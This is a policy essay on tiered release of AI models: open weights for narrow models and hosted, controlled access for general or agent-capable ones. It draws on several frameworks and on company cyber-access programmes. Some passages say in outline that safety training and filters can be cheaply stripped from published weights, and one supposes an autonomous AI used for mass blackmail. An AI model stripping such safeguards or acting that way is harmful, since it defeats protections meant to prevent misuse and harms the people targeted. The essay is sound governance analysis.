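# Tiered openness for AI models: releasing narrow models openly and keeping general models behind controlled access

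## What it means to open some AI models and close others

Tiered openness means that artificial intelligence developers release some models for anyone to download and keep, but hold others on their own servers, where the public can use them only through a website or a programming interface. In the simplest version, the open tier contains narrow models, which are built for one task. The closed tier contains general-purpose models, which perform many tasks competently, and agent-capable models, which can carry out long jobs with software tools and little supervision.

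Under a tiered rule, a developer could publish a transcription model, which only turns recorded speech into text, but would have to keep a general assistant behind a hosted service. The assistant can draft letters, write software, answer questions about chemistry and, if connected to a browser, work on a task for hours.

That would change current practice, because many of the models people download today are general assistants. According to *AI openness*, an article from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, more than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 were available for download. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt to their own uses.)

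### What a holder of the weights can do

Downloading a model mainly means downloading its weights, the numbers set during training. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, define them as the values that specify how a model turns an input into an output. In a transcription model, the input is sound and the output is text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the text comes out right, which is very expensive for a large model. Using the finished weights costs much less. It requires the model's architecture (a description of how its parts connect) and inference code (the program that feeds inputs through the model). Outsiders can write the inference code themselves, as Seger and colleagues note, so a developer that publishes the weights but withholds the code protects very little.

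Suppose a clinic downloads the transcription model. It can run the model on a machine with no internet connection, so its patients' recordings never leave the building. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the clinic's own examples to adjust its weights to local accents and drug names. It can merge the weights with those of another model, compress them to fit on a phone, or build the model into an agent, a program that lets a model act step by step with tools. It can then give the result to anyone. Toh and Jain (2026) list much the same uses in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and point out that none of them requires the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

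Someone who uses the hosted assistant sends a request and gets a reply. Some hosts offer fine-tuning, but the host runs the training and can review the examples first. A customer can also build an agent around a hosted model, but every step the agent takes passes through the host's servers, where the host can see it and stop it.

People who can change a model can also change its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters in the surrounding code. Seger and colleagues report that a user could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line. Other safeguards are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, and further training can undo them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a chat model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in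 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also weaken safeguards unintentionally.

How much this matters depends on the model. A transcription model gets few requests it should refuse, but a general assistant may contain a good deal of information about pathogens or computer intrusion, and its refusals are then a large part of what prevents people from misusing that information. Tiering is intuitively appealing largely because of this difference.

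Size limits who can run an open model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mostly from well-resourced actors. The limit is not absolute, because people can rent computing power and can often compress a model.

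### What a developer controls only while hosting

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named the hosted alternative and explained the reasons for it. Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model's abilities through a service the developer controls, without giving them what they would need to rebuild or alter the model. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that lets its holder into certain rooms of a building. He describes a model file as both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and hosting lets them use the tool without copying the information.

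The scheme needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. The developer can build them into the model or apply them as procedures, such as vetting customers, capping the number of requests or forbidding particular applications. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by retraining or copying the model. Without them, use controls do little, so publishing the weights of a carefully safeguarded assistant removes much of the protection. Whoever hosts the model can also watch for suspicious patterns, suspend an account, repair a safeguard for everyone at once, or retire the model.

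Shevlane doubts that a developer could get a similar effect by publishing most of a model and withholding the dangerous part. One example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get no text from the model unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the complete chatbot. Shevlane argues that, with this kind of know-how, no amount of disclosure permits only the good uses.

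Hosting a model also gives power to anyone who can give orders to the host. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return on 1 July. Businesses that relied on the models lost them for more than two weeks. A clinic that runs a transcription model from its own disk can't lose access to it in this way.

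One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane accepts that companies may decide badly or in their own commercial interest, and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. He also questions whether releasing weights distributes power, since recipients gain the freedom to use the technology but not a say in the rules everyone must follow. That distinction seems right, but the freedom is also valuable, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

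### Why release runs in one direction

A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. Websites where people share models and code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, counts such deletion as a real barrier to casual misuse. Deletion does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

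VibeVoice, a text-to-speech system that Microsoft (2025) released in late August 2025, is a small example. On 5 September the company announced that it had removed the text-to-speech code because it had found people using the tool in ways that went against its stated purpose. Users had already posted backup copies.

Flaws in a published model are hard to correct, just as the model itself is hard to recall. Its developer can only offer a new version, and people who were exploiting a flaw have good reason to keep the old one. A company that hosts its assistant can instead fix the single copy that everyone uses.

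Limited releases also tend to become full ones. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to selected researchers, but someone leaked them online within about a week. Keeping a model closed therefore depends as much on the developer's security as on its intentions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a closed model's weights as of December 2025, but it is doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

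Publishing a model can still be the right decision, but the developer has to judge the release on everything people may later do with the model, including uses nobody has thought of yet.

### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI as a system that people are free to use, study, modify and share for any purpose. Developers must also provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. News reports often use "open source" more loosely, for any model that can be downloaded.

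Most published models fall short of that. Meta described Llama 2 as open source, but its licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and barred people from using its outputs to train other large language models. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay argues that people who download an open-weight model still cannot see what went into it or why it behaves as it does. He calls this kind of release "open distribution".

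The missing data matters a great deal to researchers who want to trace a bias to its source, but the weights matter most for a tiered rule because a person needs them to run and alter the model. Licence terms are a weak substitute for withholding the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects had used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. The accurate term for a model with downloadable weights is "open-weight", whatever else its maker has shared. Seger and colleagues use "open-source" in their title to mean models whose architecture and weights are public, so their conclusions apply to open-weight models generally.

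### From a range of options to a rule

A model's release can fall between fully open and fully closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the ways of releasing them on a six-level scale.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer announces | Gopher (DeepMind) |
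| Gradual or staged | Obtain successive versions over a period of months | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Enter requests and read the replies | Midjourney |
| Cloud or programming interface | Send requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tune | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model on their own machines | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Also inspect the training data and code | BLOOM (BigScience) |

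Solaiman presents the scale as a trade-off. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and research, and they leave power less concentrated, while more closed systems let the developer better control the risks. A developer can move an assistant from a chat window to a programming interface and back again, but it cannot undo making the assistant downloadable, which is the step a tiered rule regulates.

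Solaiman also found that openness already varied roughly with size. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, were mostly towards the closed end. No rule required this pattern, and it did not last. By early 2026, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

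Seger and colleagues moved from description to advice. They accepted that open release had so far done much more good than harm, but argued that some highly capable models, likely to arrive soon, would be so dangerous that developers should not publish them, "at least not initially". They argued that openness helps defenders less with AI than with ordinary software. When programmers find a bug in open-source software, someone can usually write a fix, and users install it. Flaws in a large model are slow to find and have no simple patch, while an attacker who has the weights can start removing the safeguards at once. They also argued that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as staged release or special access for researchers and auditors.

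This was a forecast, and the paper acknowledged that the models of 2023 had arguably not yet reached the most dangerous level. Evidence for it has since grown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

If only some models are too dangerous to publish, a rule can restrict those and leave the rest open. Özcan and colleagues and Toh and Jain are among those who have proposed explicit tiers of this kind. Supporters hope to keep most of the benefits of openness, but how much tiers would preserve is open to dispute. An open transcription model offers privacy, low cost and adaptation to neglected languages. It is much less useful to a scientist who wants to study the inside of a general assistant, and it does little to reduce the control of the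 few firms that own one. Supporters also hope to keep models with broad or autonomous abilities where someone can monitor them and, if necessary, switch them off. At best this works for future models, because the general assistants that people have already downloaded can't be recalled.

Whether the compromise can work depends on three questions. The first is where to draw the line between open and closed models. The transcription model and the assistant are easy to tell apart, but a model that only writes software is narrow in one sense and could still be very useful to an intruder. Seger and colleagues warn that researchers have shown how to turn narrow drug-discovery tools towards designing chemical weapons. A rule might therefore sort models by breadth, by the harm they could enable, or by how much a release adds to what people can already do. The second question is how a developer can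 show that a model falls below the line when anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards and train it further. The third is whether people can combine open models to do what the closed ones do. Somebody could connect the transcription model to separate models for translation, coding and planning. If the combination performs like the general assistant, closing the assistant would achieve little.

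## How a tiered release rule assigns a model and what each tier permits

A rule that opens some models and closes others needs a procedure for placing each one, and Toh and Jain have written one detailed enough to try on examples. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model covers who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. They separate this from the question of how capable an AI system may become, though people often treat the two decisions as one. They wrote the model for public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, which would apply the same tiers to every developer.

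### Three tiers

The tiers take their names from what people use the systems for.

| Tier | Purpose | Who may use it | Weights | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Teaching, training, AI literacy | Anyone, anonymously | Open | None required |
| 2. AI for Exploration | Research, development, business use | Registered users, with stricter checks as capability rises | Open or gated | Users' identities and their use |
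| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems and the highest-stakes work | Vetted organisations | Not publicly downloadable | Identity, full logs, provenance |

Developers would deliberately limit the capability of tier 1 systems. Toh and Jain argue that a small model can provide most of the educational value with much less potential for misuse. They want such models to be as open as possible, with published training recipes where feasible.

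Tier 2 covers both open and closed weights. At the lower end, a developer might publish weights under a licence that restricts their use. At the upper end, it might host the model or offer a gated download, which means giving the file only to approved people. Toh and Jain do not specify where to draw the line between these arrangements, so a regulator that adopted their scheme would still have to settle the question that matters most to the developer of a tier 2 model. The choice between hosting and a gated download also matters, because someone with a gated download has the file and can alter it or pass it on.

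### Four axes

A system gets a provisional tier on each of four axes. For capability, Toh and Jain use three kinds of evidence, ordered from easiest to obtain to most informative: the computing power used in training, scores on standard tests, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. These evaluations test whether a model can manipulate people, copy itself, or give real help with biological, chemical or computer attacks. Toh and Jain want them to count most at the boundary between tiers 2 and 3.

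The autonomy axis has five levels. Applied to a tutoring system, they would look roughly like this:

- Level 0: the system only answers direct prompts, such as a pupil's question about fractions.
- Level 1: it uses a tool within a single turn after a person confirms, for example to look up a definition.
- Level 2: it carries out a plan of several steps, and a person checks the work at set points.
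- Level 3: it works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world, for example by emailing parents and booking lessons.
- Level 4: it can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment.

Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in tier 2.

The domain axis covers fields where mistakes or misuse would be especially harmful. Toh and Jain list biological design, control of critical infrastructure, defence, aviation, financial market operations and mass communication. A system that specialises in one of these fields belongs in a higher tier than an equally capable general-purpose system.

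The last axis combines usage and safety. The developer's declared purpose sets a minimum tier. A system for general education can be tier 1, one for research or development is at least tier 2, and one for autonomous operation or for operational use in a high-consequence domain is tier 3. A developer can't get a powerful model into tier 1 by calling it educational, because the other axes still apply.

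Evidence of safety then affects the terms within a tier. Evaluators would ask whether the model has passed the relevant tests, whether its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away, whether the developer keeps proper records, and whether the system has caused incidents. A model without this evidence gets the narrowest terms its tier allows, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies it. Strict enforcement would put open models at a disadvantage, since people have removed safety training from published weights very cheaply. Regulators should arguably be more lenient with a tutoring model that rarely needs to refuse requests, but Toh and Jain make no such exception.

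### The maximum rule and the access ceiling

The final tier is the highest that any axis indicates:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Here T is the system's tier, and T_C, T_A, T_D and T_S are the tiers, from 1 to 3, indicated by its capability, autonomy, domain consequence, and usage and safety. A system with three 1s and one 3 goes into tier 3. If the rule averaged the four instead, a developer could offset a dangerous domain with low scores elsewhere.

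A second formula limits how widely people may obtain the system:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

X is the breadth of access. It runs from 0, where nobody has access, to 1, where anyone may download the system anonymously. B is the highest value of X that the regulator permits for a system with capability C, autonomy A, domain consequence D and usage and safety indicator S. Toh and Jain require B never to rise as C, A or D rises, and never to fall as S rises. In their notation:

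∂B/∂C ≤ 0, ∂B/∂A ≤ 0, ∂B/∂D ≤ 0, ∂B/∂S ≥ 0

B reaches zero at C_max, the highest capability level they would permit. They think nobody should build or deploy a system above that level on any terms.

These conditions give directions but no numbers. To find the numbers, Toh and Jain suggest that a regulator first choose R_max, the largest expected harm it will tolerate. It would then estimate the expected harm R from the system's capability, autonomy and domain, and from K, the strength of the controls that remain under a given form of access. Wider access means weaker controls, and at X = 1 there are none left. B is the largest X at which R stays within the limit:

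B(C, A, D, S) = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}

For a weak tutoring model, the expected harm may be tolerable without controls, so B equals 1. For a frontier model, it may be tolerable only if someone logs use and can revoke access, which rules out publishing the weights. This approach is sensible, but estimates of R would be very rough. Toh and Jain themselves describe the science of evaluation as young.

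S stands for both evidence of safety, which should widen access, and declared usage, which should narrow access when the intended use is risky. The condition that B never falls as S rises fits only the evidence of safety, so a regulator would probably need a separate variable for each.

### Three models under the rule

Toh and Jain give no worked examples, so the values in this table are one reading of their criteria.

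| System | T_C | T_A | T_D | T_S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tutoring model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small protein-design model | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| The same tutoring model in an agent with tools | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The tutoring model explains school mathematics, responds only to prompts and has no dangerous speciality. If the evaluators accept its safety evidence, it gets a 1 on every axis and the developer may publish the weights.

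The protein-design model proposes molecules with a desired shape. It can't hold a conversation or write software, and it acts only when a researcher prompts it. However, biological design is one of the high-consequence domains, so the model's domain tier must be higher than tier 1, where its capability alone would place it. Toh and Jain do not specify whether that means tier 2 or 3. Laboratories might still be able to download the model in tier 2, but not in tier 3. Under the simplest tiered rule, which opens narrow models and closes general ones, the developer could publish it without further review.

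For the last case, suppose someone connects the tutoring model to a web browser, an email account and a payment card, adds a program that calls the model repeatedly, and tells it to run a tutoring business for a month. This is level 3 autonomy, which here gives T_A = 3. If the builder offers the system for autonomous operation, T_S is also 3. The system moves from tier 1 to tier 3, although the model's weights are unchanged.

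Tier 3 seems too strict for this system. A model that knows only school mathematics is unlikely to do much damage, even on a long job. Toh and Jain care about autonomy because it multiplies the consequences of misuse or malfunction, but small consequences can remain small when multiplied. Their reasoning supports considering capability and autonomy together, whereas the maximum rule lets high autonomy alone determine the tier. Applied literally, the rule could put a lot of harmless automation in the same tier as frontier models. A regulator could soften it by letting autonomy raise a system by only one tier.

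### Autonomy outside the weights

The wrapped tutoring model also raises a general problem for release rules. When a developer asks to publish a model, the regulator can examine only the weights and whatever the developer supplies with them. But how much the eventual system does on its own depends partly on what other people add later, such as tools, passwords, a program that keeps the model working, and points where a person must approve the next step.

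Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In their main example, the model, tools and computer are the same at every level, and the user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At the third level, the agent plans and carries out the work, and consults the user about preferences along the way. Because both agents use the same model, inspecting the weights would not distinguish them.

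Toh and Jain use "AI system" to mean both a model and any agent built on it, so they would treat the wrapped tutoring model as a new system with its own tier. But people may download tier 1 models anonymously, and a regulator may never learn that someone has built an agent from one. Toh and Jain argue that tiers keep failures separate because a safety failure in a tier 1 system does not give it tier 3 capability. That may be true of capability, but anyone can use an ordinary agent program to turn a tier 1 model into a system that falls in tier 3 on their autonomy axis.

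Grading the weights by how much autonomy they could support would be more workable. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) draws a similar distinction between an agent's inherent capability and the autonomy that people allow it. An evaluator could put a model into a strong agent program, give it plenty of tools, and measure how much it can do without help. The tutoring model would probably fail early and stay in tier 1. A general assistant that finished a day's work would count as agent-capable even if its developer had released it as a simple chatbot. The result would go out of date as people wrote better agent programs, so the evaluator would need to leave some margin.

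Regulators could also set rules for agents directly. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves. A company might demand a certificate before letting an agent into its systems. Certificates would help with legitimate businesses, but someone who wanted to misuse a downloaded model would have no reason to apply for one.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

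Toh and Jain consider three ways of assigning models to tiers. Developers can assign their own models, which is quick but has no independent check. Legislators can set thresholds in law, which have authority but are fairly crude and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body certifies each assignment based on published evaluations and the developer's declarations. They also want an international standards body to publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes standards for internet protocols. A certificate would cover only the model the developer submitted, because test results do not apply to versions that other people make from it.

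Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also want independent institutes to develop the thresholds and tests. Their July 2025 proposal has no numbered tiers or formula. A developer would earn the right to publish a model by showing that release is safe enough in specific threat scenarios. Özcan and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's "safety case" approach, in which a developer supports precise claims about safety with evidence and argument. They expect open access to remain appropriate for most systems.

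Özcan and colleagues' proposal could allow a developer to publish a very capable model with exceptionally durable safeguards if the evidence were good enough. Toh and Jain's would keep the same model in tier 3, because safety evidence can improve the terms within a tier but cannot offset a high capability score. This difference is mostly theoretical for now. According to Özcan and colleagues, methods for making safeguards resist tampering, or for erasing hazardous knowledge from a model, are promising but at an early stage.

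Özcan and colleagues suggest verified downloads for frontier models that exceed the safety thresholds but would be valuable to science. Only researchers with suitable credentials would receive the weights, and they would have to follow security rules. The idea comes from biomedical archives that give access only to approved researchers, such as UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American collection of genetic and health data. Other people could work with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them run experiments without obtaining the weights.

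A sandbox keeps most of the advantages of hosting, but a verified download gives them up because the developer cannot recall the file. The comparison with biomedical archives is also imperfect, because an archive can limit a research team to the records it needs, whereas a model file contains all of the model's capabilities. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge in their opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that applying the principle to AI would take careful new design. In their longer proposal, they also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

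### How the closed tier works

A company that hosts a model can restrict who uses it as well as what it will do. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could try to remove medical text from the training data, or it could keep the text and turn away customers who want to diagnose patients, which would leave the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes.

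Companies now use this approach most visibly in cybersecurity, because the skills that help a defender find a flaw in software also help an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and that it blocks less for approved professionals. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, Anthropic describes its restricted model Mythos 5.2 and its public model Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, with additional cyber and biology safeguards on Fable. The company can therefore give different people access to the same model on different terms. If it published the weights, anyone could try to remove the additional safeguards.

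The terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out three levels of access.

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
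| Specialized Access | Authorised simulated attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

The identity checks get stricter at each level. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a security firm must also show evidence of its standing, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a recent vulnerability, and attest that it carries out background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

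Approved users must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. By default, the programme also requires that people be able to review activity that automated systems flag. Organisations must replace their API keys, the codes that identify their software to the service, at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. These rules make a stolen key less useful to a thief, who would look like an approved customer while the key worked.

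Two Anthropic subscription plans let customers use up to half of their weekly allowance on the Mythos and Fable models before they have to buy credits or switch to another model. Anthropic gives no safety reason for this limit, and it may simply be managing demand. Its caps on approved users are more directly related to security. An organisation that exceeds its cap on Anthropic's developer platform loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

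Approval covers an organisation's own work. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate permission. Under the managed-service option, its clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level, and the biology safeguards stay in place. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

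OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Its contract makes customers responsible for everything anyone does with their approved credentials, forbids them to share those credentials with outsiders, and lets OpenAI suspend them without a refund. OpenAI acknowledges on the application page that these measures will not prevent all misuse. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, an OpenAI help page from when GPT-5.5 was the company's current model, states that a commercial contract does not guarantee access to the specialised cyber model.

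Hosting also lets a company restore access to a model for selected users. After a US government order in June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable Mythos 5, the government allowed the company to restore access first to a group of trusted American organisations. More than 100 companies and institutions were to regain access, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access for 100+ trusted* (2026).

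Such programmes restore only some of what people lose when weights stay closed. An independent researcher can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access but not for the higher levels. An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic, not to an independent body of the kind Toh and Jain want. Approved users also get fewer refusals but no access to the model's internal workings. Shevlane suggests that hosts could let academics run tests on those workings remotely, and Toh and Jain require structured access for auditors in tiers 2 and 3. The cybersecurity programmes serve a different purpose, so a developer that closed its best models would have to provide this kind of research access separately.

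### Release practice in 2026

Companies still largely choose their own tiers. OpenAI has published a smaller model, gpt-oss, but hosts its most capable ones, and Anthropic hosts its Claude models. Moonshot and Mistral published the weights of large general-purpose models in autumn 2026, and DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 sets out three levels. These differences limit what any one company can achieve by keeping a model closed. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated that May, scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues note that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's measures of risk, so the scores do not establish that R1 was equally dangerous. The scores do show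 that one company may publish a model roughly as capable overall as one that another company keeps closed.

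## Drawing the line by how general a model is

The simplest tiered rule sorts models by how broad their abilities are. A developer could openly release a chess program that beats every human player, but would have to host and control access to a chatbot that plays chess badly but can also write contracts and repair software.

### Why breadth might matter

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, argues for "Tool AI", powerful systems that people can reliably control. He describes narrow AI as predictable in scope. A chess program may make a move nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess, whereas a general-purpose model can do kinds of things its developers didn't expect. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and the model acquired abilities that its developers had neither intended nor predicted. Human writing records the results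 of many tasks, so a model has to learn something about those tasks to predict the writing well. A developer could probably list most of the ways to misuse a transcription model, but a similar list for a general assistant would always be incomplete.

Breadth also lets one system coordinate the steps of a large project. Aguirre imagines a crime syndicate using a fully general, autonomous AI to hack and blackmail thousands of victims while keeping up with the police and designing new schemes. Narrow tools could do parts of this work, but people would have to coordinate them. Lawful jobs also need people to coordinate narrow tools. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and his collaborators in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once it can replace the people entirely.

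Only some of these concerns are reasons to withhold weights. An assistant can replace an office worker whether it is hosted or downloaded, so the fear of replacement is a reason to limit what companies build or deploy. Unforeseen misuse is a much better reason to keep a model closed, because a host can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw at release. Concern about agents also supports hosting to some extent.

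Breadth is also only worrying in combination with competence. A small chatbot may attempt almost anything and do most of it poorly.

### Aguirre's three-part test

Aguirre therefore considers generality together with two other properties. He calls a system strong in each under these conditions:

- **Autonomy:** it can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or people could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars qualify, but GPT-4 does not.
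- **Generality:** it has a wide scope, can do tasks its developers did not specifically train it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. For a general model, this means a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies, but GPT-4 does not.

A model's risk tier depends on how many strengths it has, and there is a separate limit on computing power above all the tiers. Aguirre measures computing power in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

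| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, including a kill switch nobody can remove |
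| RT-4 | Over 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

By these examples, AlphaFold and GPT-4 both seem to belong in RT-1, AlphaFold for its intelligence and GPT-4 for its generality. The simplest tiered rule would instead release AlphaFold openly and keep GPT-4 behind controlled access. Aguirre's test becomes much stricter only when strengths combine, as they would in an expert-level general assistant that could work alone for hours.

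He also proposes strict liability for systems strong in all three properties, which would make their developers responsible for harm even when they are not at fault. A developer could avoid this liability by making an approved case that a system is weak, narrow or passive. A narrow system is designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. A passive one has very little ability to act or complete complex tasks without direct human control, "even under modest modification". That last condition would be hard to meet for a general model with public weights.

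The tiers cover training and deployment, with no separate rule on publishing weights, but Aguirre addresses open models elsewhere in the essay. He opposes exempting open-weight models from the safety criteria, and he wants assessors to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model. He calls for "strong restrictions" on public releases, similar to those on the details of nuclear and explosive technology. He also doubts that open models would do much to spread power, because a few companies still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives.

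This is not a proposal to open narrow models and close general ones, though in practice RT-3 would still rule out open weights, because no developer can guarantee a kill switch on someone else's computer. Developers could still publish weights in RT-1 and RT-2 if the safety case accounted for people removing the safeguards. Aguirre would also make an exception for an expert virology model, giving it closer scrutiny even if it were narrow and passive, because of the harm it could do rather than its breadth.

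### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act has the most developed legal definition of a general-purpose model. Article 3(63) covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" however its developer releases it, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The Act uses this definition to decide who must document a model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, not to decide whether a developer may publish weights. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties under certain conditions.

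A developer can't tell from the definition how wide a "wide range" is. The European Commission decided that a precise list of capabilities was not feasible, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) use a two-part indicative test instead. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text (including computer code) or audio, or turn text into images or video.

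The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. By this estimate, a model with one billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 10 billion reaches it after about 1.7 trillion.

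The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers image and video generators narrower, but still flexible enough to count as general-purpose. A model that passes the indicative test is not general-purpose if it lacks real breadth, and a model with that breadth can qualify even if it fails the test. The Commission gives several examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

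| What the developer trained the model on or for | Passes the indicative test | Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A broad range of internet text | Yes | Probably general-purpose |
| Transcribing speech, or generating speech from text | Yes | Not general-purpose if it can do only that |
| Sharpening images or filling in missing parts | Yes | Not general-purpose if it can do only that |
| Generating music from prompts and lyrics | Yes | Not general-purpose if it can do only that |
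| Playing chess or video games | No | Not general-purpose |
| Modelling the weather | No | Not general-purpose |

These examples are a useful precedent for a tiered rule because they establish that a large model can be narrow. They are less helpful in a disputed case. The Commission excludes a transcription model if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, but does not explain how to check this. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that "significant generality" remains undefined. The compute threshold mainly filters out small models, and the type of output provides most of the information about a model's breadth.

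The line is also very low for a rule that would forbid publication. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that, when the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. The Commission had originally proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts. A low threshold is tolerable when it triggers paperwork, but as a limit on open release it would close many models small enough to run on a laptop. Even the EU reserves its heavier safety duties for models that may pose systemic risk, which it presumes above 10^25 FLOP.

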